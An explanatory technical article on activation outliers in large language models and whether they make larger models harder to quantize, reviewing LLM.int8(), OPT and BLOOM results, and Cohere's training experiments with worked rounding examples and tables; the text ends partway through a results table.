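# Do Activation Outliers Grow with Model Size, and Are Larger Language Models Harder to Quantize?

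## How quantization works and why one large value does damage

Quantization makes a neural network smaller and faster by representing its numbers with fewer bits. A large language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, and developers usually store each one in 16 bits. At that precision, GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, needs at least 350 gigabytes of memory, according to *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022). Using eight bits per number would halve that, and using four would quarter it. But storing numbers in fewer bits introduces rounding errors, which can make the model's predictions worse.

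How much quantization harms a language model may depend on the model's size. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) reported in *LLM.int8()* that a few extremely large values spread through every layer of language models at about 6.7 billion parameters, and that ordinary 8-bit quantization began to fail at the same size. Readers need to know where these values occur and how rounding affects the numbers around them to judge that report and the experiments that followed.

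### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. Each position in the list is called a *feature dimension* or, in some papers, a "channel". *Activations* are the numbers the model computes while processing a text. They change with the text, whereas the *weights*, the numbers learned in training, stay the same.

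The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA2-7B). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both consist mainly of matrix multiplications. In the Llama design, as described in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), the attention block multiplies the vectors by three weight matrices to produce "queries", "keys" and "values", and by a fourth to combine the results. The feed-forward block has two matrices that expand the vector, typically to three or four times its length, and one that returns it to its original length. According to Dettmers and colleagues, these matrices hold about 95% of the parameters and account for 65 to 85% of the computation in models of 6.7 billion parameters and more, so they are the natural thing to quantize.

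A block does not replace the vector it receives. It adds its output to it:

new vector = old vector + block(norm(old vector))

The running sum is called the *residual stream*. Since every block only adds to the stream, a large value from an early block stays there until a later block adds its negative. Sun and colleagues observed that in Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks add extreme values in a few dimensions, the middle blocks add amounts two or three orders of magnitude smaller, and a few blocks near the end cancel the extreme values.

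The "norm" in the formula is a normalisation layer, which brings each token's vector to a standard overall size before the block multiplies it. Llama's version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean first. Both usually then multiply each dimension by a learned factor. Dividing every entry by the same number doesn't remove extreme values, because an entry fifty times as large as its neighbours remains fifty times as large.

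### Rounding with one scale

The most common method is *absmax* quantization. It divides every value in a group by the group's largest magnitude, multiplies by 127 and rounds to the nearest integer:

q = round(127 × x / max|x|)

Multiplying the quantized integer q by the step, max|x| / 127 for 8 bits, gives an approximation of x. For N bits, the divisor is 2^(N−1) − 1, which is 7 for 4 bits. The step is the distance between neighbouring values that the format can represent, and at a given bit width it depends only on the largest absolute value in the group.

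The table shows the values recovered after quantizing the activations 0.5, −1.2, 0.8 and 60 together, and after quantizing only the first three.

| Setting | Step | 0.5 returns as | −1.2 returns as | 0.8 returns as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, with the 60 | 0.47 | 0.47 | −1.42 | 0.94 |
| 4 bits, with the 60 | 8.57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 bits, without the 60 | 0.009 | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.80 |
| 4 bits, without the 60 | 0.17 | 0.51 | −1.20 | 0.86 |

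The 60 is recovered exactly in both cases, but the other values lose precision. In 8 bits they are limited to the seven integers from −3 to 3, out of 255 available, and in 4 bits they all round to zero. In this example, removing the 60 improves accuracy more than doubling the number of bits does, since the last row is more accurate than the first.

As a rule of thumb, if rounding errors are spread evenly over the width of a step Δ, their variance is Δ²/12 (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025, *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly*). The value of 60 makes the 8-bit step fifty times as wide, which multiplies the variance by 2,500.

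Real activations look much like this. Xiao and colleagues found outliers about 100 times as large as most other activations, which left the ordinary dimensions only two or three usable levels in 8 bits. In a blog post, *llm int8 and emergent features* (2022), Tim Dettmers gives a typical vector of nine values between −2.11 and 0.34 followed by −67. After conversion to 8 bits and back, the nine values become four different numbers (0, 0.53, −0.53 and −2.11). The average error is 0.12, compared with about 0.015 for vectors without an outlier, and such errors accumulate from layer to layer. Reducing the large value is risky because the model's accuracy depends on it.

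*Zeropoint* quantization wastes less of the range. Absmax reserves as many integers for values down to −60 as for values up to 60, although nothing in the example lies below −1.2. Zeropoint quantization maps the actual range, from minimum to maximum, onto all 256 integers from −128 to 127. It needs two constants, which Hugging Face's *Quantization concepts*, a guide from the company that hosts most open models, defines as follows:

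S = (max − min) / 255

Z = −128 − round(min / S)

The quantized value is q = round(x/S + Z), and S × (q − Z) recovers x approximately. For the four activations, S is 61.2/255, or 0.24, and Z is −123. The small values are recovered as 0.48, −1.20 and 0.72. This step is half the absmax step, which helps when the large values all have the same sign. But it is still about 25 times the step absmax would use without the 60. The offset Z also adds extra terms to every matrix multiplication, which can make the method slow on hardware without a special instruction to handle the offset.

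### Which values share a scale

A large value reduces precision only for the values that share its scale. Activations can be arranged in a matrix with one row per token and one column per feature dimension. A single value of 60 makes rounding coarser for every token if the whole matrix shares one scale, but only for its own token if each row has its own scale.

Xiao and colleagues found that outliers stay in the same dimensions across tokens. A scale per row therefore doesn't help much, though it would if only a few tokens had large values. Suppose the next two tokens in the example are (−0.3, 0.9, 1.1, 55) and (0.7, −0.4, 0.2, 63). Even with a separate scale for each row, the 8-bit steps are too wide, at 0.43 and 0.50. A scale per column would solve the problem. The fourth column would keep its wide step, but the first, whose largest magnitude is 0.7, would have a step of 0.006.

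Xiao and colleagues tested all three choices on OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta, and averaged its accuracy over four standard tasks. The 16-bit model scored 69.5%. With 8-bit activations, it scored 33.1% using one scale for the whole matrix, 32.9% using one scale per token, and 69.4% using one scale per feature dimension.

They could only simulate the last of these, however, and the reason lies in the arithmetic of matrix multiplication. Each output is a sum over feature dimensions, activation times weight. If token t has scale a and output column j of the weight matrix has scale b, both factors come out in front:

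output ≈ a × b × (sum of integer × integer)

When every term shares the same scales, the chip can do the whole sum in fast integer arithmetic and apply the scales once at the end. A separate scale for each feature dimension would differ from term to term, so it would have to be applied inside the sum, which the fast routines can't do. LLM.int8() works around this by multiplying the few outlier dimensions separately in 16 bits. The 4-bit format MXFP4 gives every block of 32 values its own scale, so a large value reduces the precision of at most 31 others.

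### What is rounded, and when

The notation WxAy describes a quantization recipe with x-bit weights and y-bit activations. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects published results for the common recipes on models of 9 to 20 billion parameters.

- *Weight-only* quantization, such as W4A16, stores the weights in 4 bits and converts them back to 16 bits for the multiplication. It saves memory and the time spent moving weights around. It never rounds the activations, so a 60 among them does none of the damage in the table above.
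- *W8A8* rounds both to 8 bits, and the multiplication itself runs in 8 bits.
- *W4A4* rounds both to 4 bits. Absmax then leaves 15 integers for all the activations that share a scale.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 8-bit recipes that Kadvani and colleagues found stayed within 0.77 points of the 16-bit model, and 4-bit weights lowered the score by 0.43 to 1.43 points. In the one test with both weights and activations at 4 bits (W4A4), Qwen3-14B lost 1.63 points. These small losses come from methods designed to account for outliers. Plain rounding can do far worse, as it did with OPT-66B.

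*Post-training quantization* (PTQ) rounds a finished model, while *quantization-aware training* (QAT) simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop learning, so QAT methods typically substitute an estimate of the slope when they update the weights. QAT usually gives better accuracy at low bit-widths, but PTQ is a more direct test of how fragile a given model is, because the weights haven't been adapted to rounding.

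### What counts as an outlier

Researchers define outliers in several ways, and the definitions do not all refer to the same thing. Dettmers and colleagues define an *outlier feature* as a feature dimension (a whole column of the activation matrix) that reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions.

A *massive activation* is a single number. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the activations around it. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among about 40,000 activations at a given layer, located at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The same model had ten outlier features by the 2022 definition, none of which was in a dimension with massive activations. The distinction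 matters for quantization because using a separate scale for each token can confine the damage from a massive activation to the few tokens where it occurs, but cannot do this for an outlier feature.

Both definitions depend on fixed thresholds. Two other measures ask only how far the largest values stand out from the rest, and He, Noci and colleagues (2024) define both in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. For *kurtosis*, they take the root mean square s of each feature dimension over all tokens and compute

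kurtosis = mean(s⁴) / (mean(s²))²

where the means run over the dimensions. The result is 1 when all dimensions are equally large, and it approaches the number of dimensions when one dwarfs the others. The *max-to-median ratio* divides the largest magnitude in a token's vector by the median magnitude, usually averaged over tokens. For the vector with the 60, kurtosis is 3.99 out of a possible 4, and the max-to-median ratio is 60. Some papers compute kurtosis over individual activations instead. The reference point is then 3, the value for a normal distribution, so the numbers are not comparable between the two conventions.

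The simplest measure is the largest activation anywhere in the model, which Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) use in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*. It can give a different result from the other measures. For example, the largest activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, is 7,968, but the model has no massive activation by the definition above because that value is only about 574 times the median at its token, 13.9.

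"Larger models have more outliers" can mean that outliers affect more feature dimensions, that they reach more layers and tokens, or that their values are larger. These measures don't always rise together. Dettmers and colleagues found four outlier dimensions in a model with 1.3 billion parameters and five in one with 2.7 billion. But from the smaller model to the larger, the share of layers affected fell from 64% to 52%, the share of token positions affected fell from 47% to 18%, and the median magnitude of the most common outlier fell from 21 to 16.

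### Two claims about size

The usual measure of damage is *perplexity*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better. Some papers instead report the logarithm of perplexity, called the "loss", which increases by about 0.095 when perplexity rises from 10 to 11. *Quantization loss* means the increase in either measure after quantization, or the fall in accuracy on a set of tasks. Larger models usually start from a lower perplexity, so a large model can lose more than a small one and still predict text better after quantization.

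The 2022 report claims that activation outliers grow with model size, in any of the three senses, and that larger models lose more accuracy when quantized. The worked vector shows how the first claim could explain the second, but either could be true without the other. Isolating the outlier dimensions can preserve the accuracy of a model with many outliers, and weight-only quantization can harm a model for reasons unrelated to its activations. Even with W4A4, where outliers should matter most, *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) found that neither kurtosis nor the max-to-median ratio predicted which models would keep their accuracy.

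## LLM.int8() (2022): outlier features in models up to 13 billion parameters

Researchers had found outlier dimensions in much smaller models before LLM.int8(). BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 110 million parameters and represents each token by 768 numbers. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) identified two outlier dimensions in it and set the normalisation parameters for both to zero in every layer. This changed only 48 numbers but raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random dimensions raised it to 2.31. Even in BERT-small, which has four layers, disabling outlier dimensions raised the loss from 2.26 to 2.93. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that the size of the values in these dimensions correlates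 with how common a token is in the training text. In *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) connected the outliers to quantization. Rounding BERT-base's activations to 8 bits lowered its average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, from 83.06 to 70.25, while rounding only the weights did not lower it (83.23). They traced most of the damage to outliers in a few dimensions. Outliers can therefore ruin 8-bit quantization at 110 million parameters, and LLM.int8() added a claim about how they spread as models grow.

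### Counting outlier features in ten models

Dettmers and colleagues examined ten models with 117 million to 13 billion parameters: four versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, five Meta models called Fairseq after the software used to train them, and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI.

LLM.int8() defines an outlier feature as a dimension with values of magnitude 6 or more in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. The researchers chose the magnitude cut-off because the damage from 8-bit rounding stopped when they used 16 bits for every dimension containing a value that large. They chose the other two cut-offs so that only one dimension would qualify in the smallest model, whose size they give as 125 million parameters. In their results, though, the model with a single outlier feature is the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, and the 125-million-parameter Fairseq model has two.

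The series starts at one because of the cut-offs the researchers chose, and other cut-offs would give other counts. The fixed threshold of 6 suits these ten models, whose ordinary activations usually lie between −3.5 and 3.5. But with the same threshold, *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) found no outlier features in the models that the AI company Cohere trained for the study.

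The table lists the ten models in order of perplexity on C4, a large collection of web text. The last column refers to each model's most common outlier.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier features | Layers affected | Token positions affected | Median magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% | 7 |
| GPT-2 | 345M | 26.0 | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
| Fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% | 23 |
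| GPT-2 | 762M | 22.6 | 2 | 31% | 16% | 6 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

(The 6 for the 762-million-parameter GPT-2 is a little misleading. Its outlier takes both signs and has a median of −6, but about half of its values have a magnitude of 9 or more.)

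In the two largest models, outliers appear in every layer and at about three quarters of the token positions, but in very few dimensions. The 6.7-billion-parameter model produces about 150,000 outlier values while processing 2,048 tokens, all in six of its 4,096 dimensions. The 13-billion-parameter model has seven outlier dimensions.

### Setting the outliers to zero

Dettmers and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these dimensions by setting them to zero and letting the change carry through all the layers. Perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%. When they zeroed seven random dimensions instead, it rose by about 0.1%.

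LLM.int8() also measured the effect on attention, one layer at a time so that errors in one layer couldn't affect the next. An attention block gives each token a set of shares, adding up to 100%, that determine how much it takes from each of the other tokens. Removing the outliers reduced the average largest share from about 40% to about 20%, while removing the random dimensions reduced it by at most 0.3%.

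Models smaller than 6.7 billion parameters also show this dependence. Zeroing the outlier reduced the largest share from 45% to 19% in the smallest GPT-2, and from 35% to 13% in the 6.7-billion-parameter model. In BERT, Bondarenko and colleagues found that outliers lead most tokens in certain attention heads to attend to the separator token, which carries little information. When Puccetti and colleagues zeroed BERT's outlier parameters, the strong attention to such special tokens disappeared. Outliers seem to concentrate attention on a few tokens in both small and large models. The models in the table differ in how many layers and positions the outliers affect.

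The experiment also explains why simply clipping the large values before rounding doesn't work. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) tested a mild form of clipping on BERT-base by ignoring the most extreme values when setting the scale, but this did not restore the model's accuracy.

The ablation shows that the outliers matter to the model. But absmax quantization harms the small values around the outliers, not the outliers themselves, so a different experiment is needed to show that the outliers cause quantization to fail.

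### The claimed phase shift at 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden "phase shift" between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. In their table, the share of layers with outliers rises from 62% to 100% between these sizes, and the share of token positions from 28% to 75%. (Their main text gives the starting values as 65% and 35%.)

The two models on either side of the step are GPT-J and a Fairseq model. Different organisations trained them with different software and data, so the 12% difference in size is only one of several possible explanations for the step. Comparing models within the Fairseq series is fairer. Between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters in that series, outliers spread from 52% to 100% of layers and from 18% to 75% of positions. This increase is large, but the series has no model in between to show whether it is abrupt, so the results can't support a threshold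 as precise as 6.7 billion.

There is also only one model of each kind at each size, so nobody knows how much the numbers would vary if Meta trained the same model twice. Results with BERT suggest some variation, since the copy of BERT-medium that Kovaleva and colleagues trained had one outlier dimension, while the published model has two. A difference of one between neighbouring rows of the table may therefore mean very little.

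Size predicts the other columns imperfectly too. The Fairseq model with 1.3 billion parameters has four outlier features, but GPT-2 with 1.5 billion has only two. Outliers in the 125-million-parameter Fairseq model have a median magnitude of 23, compared with 17 in GPT-J, which is 48 times its size. A quarter of the smaller model's outlier values have a magnitude of at least 40, which is the median for the model with 6.7 billion parameters.

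Dettmers and colleagues noticed the problem with using model size as a predictor and proposed perplexity as a better one. When the models are ranked from highest to lowest perplexity, the number of outlier features never falls from one model to the next. They conclude that outliers spread across layers smoothly and exponentially as perplexity decreases, rather than suddenly. Model size would then matter mainly because larger models usually predict text better. More or better training data could have the same effect.

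Training runs of a single model provide some evidence for this, because the model's size stays fixed. In the BERT-medium run, the parameters of the outlier dimension began to diverge from the rest after about 50,000 steps, around when perplexity began to fall. In saved copies of a BERT-base model, Puccetti and colleagues found that removing the outliers began to clearly hurt performance after 80,000 steps. Neither study shows whether the outliers cause the better predictions or result from them.

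The smooth curve is less convincing for the share of layers than for the count. As perplexity falls from 15.9 to 14.4 to 13.8, the share goes from 64% to 52% to 62%, then reaches 100% at 13.3, so most of the rise among the better models happens within half a point of perplexity. The paper's graph looks gradual partly because it shows a smoothed line through ten points.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between families. The Fairseq models were trained partly on text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that is also the source of C4, which may have given them an advantage over GPT-2 when perplexity was measured on C4. Every model in the table with four or more outlier features is either a Fairseq model or GPT-J, and every GPT-2 model has one or two. We therefore can't use the table to separate the effect of lower perplexity from the effect of how each organisation trained its models.

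### Which sizes lose most in 8 bits

Dettmers and colleagues measured both outliers and quantization loss in the Fairseq models, so the two can be compared directly. The next table gives the models' perplexity on C4 at full precision and with 8-bit weights and activations. "Row scales" means a separate scale for each token's activations. "Row and column scales" adds a separate scale for each column of the weight matrix, a combination the paper calls vector-wise quantization.

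| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision (32 bits) | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax, one scale per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Zeropoint, one scale per matrix | 56.66 | 16.24 | 14.76 | 13.49 | 13.94 |
| Absmax, row scales | 30.93 | 17.08 | 15.24 | 14.13 | 16.49 |
| Absmax, row and column scales | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
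| Zeropoint, row and column scales | 25.72 | 15.94 | 14.36 | 13.38 | 13.47 |
| Absmax, row scales, outliers in 16 bits | 30.76 | 16.19 | 14.65 | 13.25 | 12.46 |
| LLM.int8(): row and column scales, outliers in 16 bits | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

Under plain absmax, the smallest model degrades the most by far, with its perplexity more than tripling. Perplexity rises by 4 to 10% in the three middle models and by 53% in the 13-billion-parameter model, which makes it worse than the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The claim that larger models lose more accuracy therefore fits the right-hand side of the table but not the left.

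Quantization also fails at a larger model size than the one where outliers jump. At 6.7 billion parameters, outliers already affect every layer and three quarters of the positions. With row and column scales, however, this model loses only 6%, about the same as the 1.3-billion-parameter model, whose outliers reach fewer layers and positions. The loss grows to 32% at 13 billion parameters. According to the paper's text, absmax makes models above 2.7 billion parameters worse than smaller ones, but in the table the 6.7-billion-parameter model still beats the 2.7-billion-parameter one under every method.

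Between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, the spread of the outliers hardly changes, while their median magnitude grows from 40 to 58. If the largest values grew at the same rate, each rounding step would be 45% wider and the variance of the rounding errors would roughly double, but the relative loss grew about fivefold. Dettmers and colleagues attribute the failure at this size to both larger outliers and the accumulation of errors from layer to layer. The accumulation may explain much of the failure.

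The 125-million-parameter model is harder to explain. Its large outliers, like those in BERT-base, probably contribute. But the 1.3-billion-parameter model has outliers of similar size in more layers and at more positions, and plain absmax raises its perplexity by only 4%. With row scales only, keeping the outliers in 16 bits lowers the small model's perplexity only slightly, from 30.93 to 30.76. The model recovers when the weight columns also get their own scales, which suggests that its weights are part of the problem. At 13 billion parameters, keeping the outliers in 16 bits undoes the whole loss, with or without separate scales for the weight columns.

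### Multiplying the outliers separately

The last row of the table is the method that gave the paper its name. It splits the sum over feature dimensions behind each output into two parts, computes them at different precisions and adds the results:

output ≈ (sum over outlier dimensions of activation × weight) + a × b × (sum over the other dimensions of integer × integer)

As before, a and b are the scales of the activation row and the weight column. The procedure for each matrix multiplication is as follows.

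1. Search the activations for values with a magnitude of 6 or more, and set aside every feature dimension that contains one.
2. Multiply those dimensions by the matching rows of the weight matrix in 16 bits.
3. Quantize the remaining activations with one scale per row and the remaining weights with one scale per column, and multiply them as 8-bit integers.
4. Multiply the integer results by the two scales, and add them to the results of step 2.

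The token in the earlier example has the activations 0.5, −1.2, 0.8 and 60. If the matching weights are 0.4, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.02, the correct output is 0.64. Plain 8-bit absmax quantization of the activations gives 0.49, even if the weights stay exact. With the split, the outlier contributes exactly 60 × 0.02 = 1.2. The other three activations share a scale based on their largest magnitude, 1.2, and contribute −0.561, which brings the total to 0.639.

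Memory use rises by only about 0.1% for models up to 13 billion parameters, because more than 99.9% of the values still go through the 8-bit multiplication. Hugging Face's *A Gentle Introduction to 8-bit Matrix Multiplication for transformers at scale* (2022) describes an implementation that stores all the weights in 8 bits and converts those used in step 2 back to 16 bits. In that version, the outlier activations are the only numbers in the multiplication that aren't rounded to 8 bits.

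The paper's strongest evidence that outliers cause the loss is the result at 13 billion parameters. The split treats at most seven of about 5,000 dimensions differently, yet perplexity drops from 16.48 to 12.45, exactly the full-precision value. The method still rounds nearly everything in every layer, so the loss would have remained if large models were simply more sensitive to rounding of any kind. Errors may well build up through the layers, but without the outliers in the shared scales, they are too small to add up to a loss.

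Zeropoint quantization provides a second check on whether wide quantization steps cause the damage. All six outlier dimensions at 6.7 billion parameters, and six of the seven at 13 billion, are one-sided, meaning that their values are all positive or all negative. For such values, zeropoint steps are about half as wide as absmax steps, so zeropoint should do less damage if wide steps are the cause. With one scale per matrix, it reduces the loss at 13 billion parameters from 53% to 12%. Once the outliers go through the 16-bit multiplication, the two methods give the same perplexity at this size, as one would expect if the one-sided outliers were the only reason for zeropoint's advantage.

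Both results show how outliers damage a model, but not that model size creates them. A small model with similar outliers could be damaged in the same way.

### OPT and BLOOM at 175 billion parameters

For larger models, Dettmers and colleagues turned to OPT, a series from Meta that runs from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They measured average accuracy on four tasks without any task-specific training. Ordinary 8-bit quantization, with row and column scales, followed the 16-bit accuracy at small sizes and broke down from 6.7 billion parameters on. LLM.int8() kept the 16-bit accuracy up to 175 billion. They published this result as a graph, but Xiao and colleagues give figures for the same four tasks, using one activation scale per token:

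| Precision | 6.7B | 13B | 30B | 66B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 64.9% | 65.6% | 67.9% | 69.5% | 71.6% |
| 8 bits | 42.5% | 33.0% | 33.1% | 32.9% | 31.7% |

OPT matches the claim about 6.7 billion parameters much better than the Fairseq models do. It loses 22 points at that size and almost everything at 13 billion.

Beyond 13 billion parameters, the curve reveals little about the effect of size, because the quantized models already score near the 31% or so expected from random guessing. Two of the tasks offer two answers, one offers four, and the last asks for a missing word, which is almost impossible to guess. The gap between the two rows widens from 33 to 40 points only because the 16-bit models improve while the quantized ones stay near the level of guessing. Perplexity has no such limit. When Xiao and colleagues quantized OPT-175B with one activation scale per matrix,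 its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.99 to 93,080, whereas LLM.int8() kept it at 11.10.

BLOOM-176B, a multilingual model from the BigScience collaboration, is about the same size as the largest OPT model but behaves very differently. Xiao and colleagues compared the two on the same four tasks.

| Method | OPT-175B | BLOOM-176B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 71.6% | 68.2% |
| Plain 8 bits, one activation scale per matrix | 32.3% | 64.2% |
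| LLM.int8() | 71.4% | 68.0% |

Plain 8-bit quantization leaves OPT scoring no better than guessing but lowers BLOOM's score by only 4 points. *ZeroQuant-V2* (2023) found the same contrast across both model series. With 8-bit activations, OPT models with 6.7 billion or more parameters did very badly, and the larger ones had even worse perplexity, while BLOOM did not fail at any size up to 176 billion. A large parameter count is therefore not enough to make plain 8-bit quantization fail, and something about how Meta designed or trained OPT must contribute.

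LLM.int8() works for both OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B. In Hugging Face's own tests, no accuracy score changed by more than 0.9 points, and the largest change was an improvement. But Dettmers and colleagues' table of outlier features covers only other model families, up to 13 billion parameters, so the paper cannot show whether BLOOM tolerates rounding because it has fewer or smaller outliers.

### Dettmers's own interpretation

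In his blog post, published two days after the paper, Dettmers gave a more speculative account and warned that the findings he had left out of the paper were less certain. In his view, transformers use outlier dimensions to remove information that isn't relevant in context. If one dimension always holds a value near −60, a layer can suppress any feature by giving that dimension a positive weight when calculating the feature. The product is a large negative number, which the next non-linear function turns into something close to zero.

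The mechanism works best if all layers use the same dimension, and Dettmers describes more of them doing so as models grow. At 125 million parameters, outliers appear in the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. Between 350 million and 1.3 billion, they also appear in the feed-forward blocks and attention outputs, but the dimension can vary between layers and between batches of text. About 60% of layers use the same dimension at 2.7 to 6 billion parameters, and all of them do at around 6.7 billion. Dettmers can call emergence both gradual and a phase shift because, on this account, a gradual process ends in an abrupt change.

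He also reports that outliers then grow quickly, from about 15 in a 6-billion-parameter model to about 60 at 13 billion and about 95 in OPT-66B. He takes the slower growth between 13 and 66 billion parameters as a sign that the rapid phase is temporary. These three values come from three model families, since the 6-billion-parameter model in the paper is GPT-J and the 13-billion-parameter one is a Fairseq model. The 125-million-parameter Fairseq model, with its median of 23, doesn't fit the sequence.

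Dettmers concludes from the phase shift that transformers below and above 6.7 billion parameters are two different types, and that researchers should not generalise from one to the other. BLOOM's quantization results are hard to reconcile with this view, because the model is 26 times as large as the supposed threshold and still tolerates plain 8-bit rounding far better than OPT-6.7B.

He suggests that researchers who can't afford to train large models measure outliers in models of 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters and extrapolate from there. The paper's own data show how uncertain such a forecast would be. Outliers affect 25%, 64% and 52% of layers in the three smallest Fairseq models, and the jump to 100% in the next largest model could not be predicted from those figures.

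## Cohere's training experiments (2023): a 52-billion-parameter model without the outliers

Plain 8-bit quantization reduces OPT-175B's accuracy to the level of random guessing but lowers that of the similarly sized BLOOM-176B by only 4 points. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Arash Ahmadian, Saurabh Dash and colleagues at Cohere asked whether training settings could explain such contrasts. They trained 17 models from scratch, with 410 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest lost no accuracy when quantized to 8 bits and had no outlier features by the definition in LLM.int8().

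### Training settings of three large models

The experiments varied four settings.

- *Weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.
- *Gradient clipping* limits how strongly one batch of text can change the model. The gradient is the list of changes that the batch calls for, and clipping scales it down if its overall size exceeds a threshold.
- *Dropout* sets a random share of each block's outputs to zero during training.
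- The *number format* is one of two 16-bit formats in which developers do most of the training arithmetic. The format bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes than fp16, but with less precision.

The table compares these settings for OPT, BLOOM and GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu.AI. The settings come from *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), *BLOOM* (BigScience collaboration, 2022) and *GLM-130B* (2022). The first row shows the fall in accuracy that Xiao and colleagues measured with plain 8-bit quantization, using partly different tasks for GLM-130B.

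| | OPT-175B | BLOOM-176B | GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost in 8 bits | 39.3 | 4.0 | 46.9 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clipping threshold | 1.0, at times 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dropout | 0.1 | none | 0.1 |
| Number format | fp16 | bf16 | fp16 |

All three developers used the same weight decay, so weight decay can't explain the contrast. The two models that fail were both trained with dropout and fp16, while BLOOM-176B was trained with neither. Ahmadian and colleagues point to the number format, noting that BLOOM-176B was the only open model of its kind above 50 billion parameters they knew of that had been trained in bf16.

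The smaller BLOOM models don't fit this explanation. BigScience trained every BLOOM model up to 7.1 billion parameters in fp16, and *ZeroQuant-V2* found that 8-bit activations didn't make BLOOM fail at any size, but OPT-6.7B lost 22 points. The 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM and OPT-6.7B have the same weight decay and clipping threshold, and presumably the same number format, since Meta used fp16 for its largest model. If so, dropout is the only one of the four settings that differs.

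OPT and BLOOM also differ in ways unrelated to these settings. Meta trained OPT mostly on English text, while BigScience trained BLOOM on many languages. Their feed-forward blocks use different non-linear functions. BLOOM has an additional normalisation layer directly after the token vectors enter the model, which BigScience added because it made training more stable. BLOOM also represents word order with ALiBi, a method that weakens attention between distant tokens, whereas OPT learns a separate vector for each position.

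### One architecture, several training recipes

To isolate the effects of the four settings, Ahmadian and colleagues kept the architecture and data fixed. They trained each variant of a GPT-style transformer from random weights on web text from Common Crawl and C4. Each variant trained for 75,000 steps, or about 39 billion tokens if every batch contained 256 full-length sequences, compared with 341 billion tokens for BLOOM-7.1B.

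Cohere's researchers first compared training recipes on models with 410 million parameters, but quantization did so little damage at that size that they moved the comparison to 6 billion. Training one 6-billion-parameter variant took about 72 hours on 128 Google TPU cores. The 52-billion-parameter model took roughly 20 days on 2,048 cores, so testing every recipe at that size was impractical. They chose a recipe using the 6-billion-parameter variants, then used it to train models of 410 million, 6 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters for more than 200,000 steps.

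The researchers ran eight tests on each model before and after quantizing its weights and activations to 8 bits. They used the method with row and column scales and did not treat outliers specially. For each test, they divided the change in score by the original score, then averaged the eight percentages. The results for the 6-billion-parameter variants were as follows.

| Format | Weight decay | Clipping | Dropout | Average change in 8 bits |
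|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 0.1 | none | none | −0.09% |
| bf16 | 0.01 | none | none | −0.26% |
| bf16 | 0.001 | none | none | −1.36% |
| bf16 | 0.001 | 1.0 | none | +0.41% |
| bf16 | 0.01 | 1.0 | none | +0.77% |
| bf16 | 0.1 | 1.0 | none | +0.32% |
| bf16 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | +0.31% |
| bf16 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.27% |
| bf16 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.57% |
| fp16 | 0.1 | 1.0 | none | −0.76% |
| fp16 | 0.01 | 1.0 | none | −1.73% |

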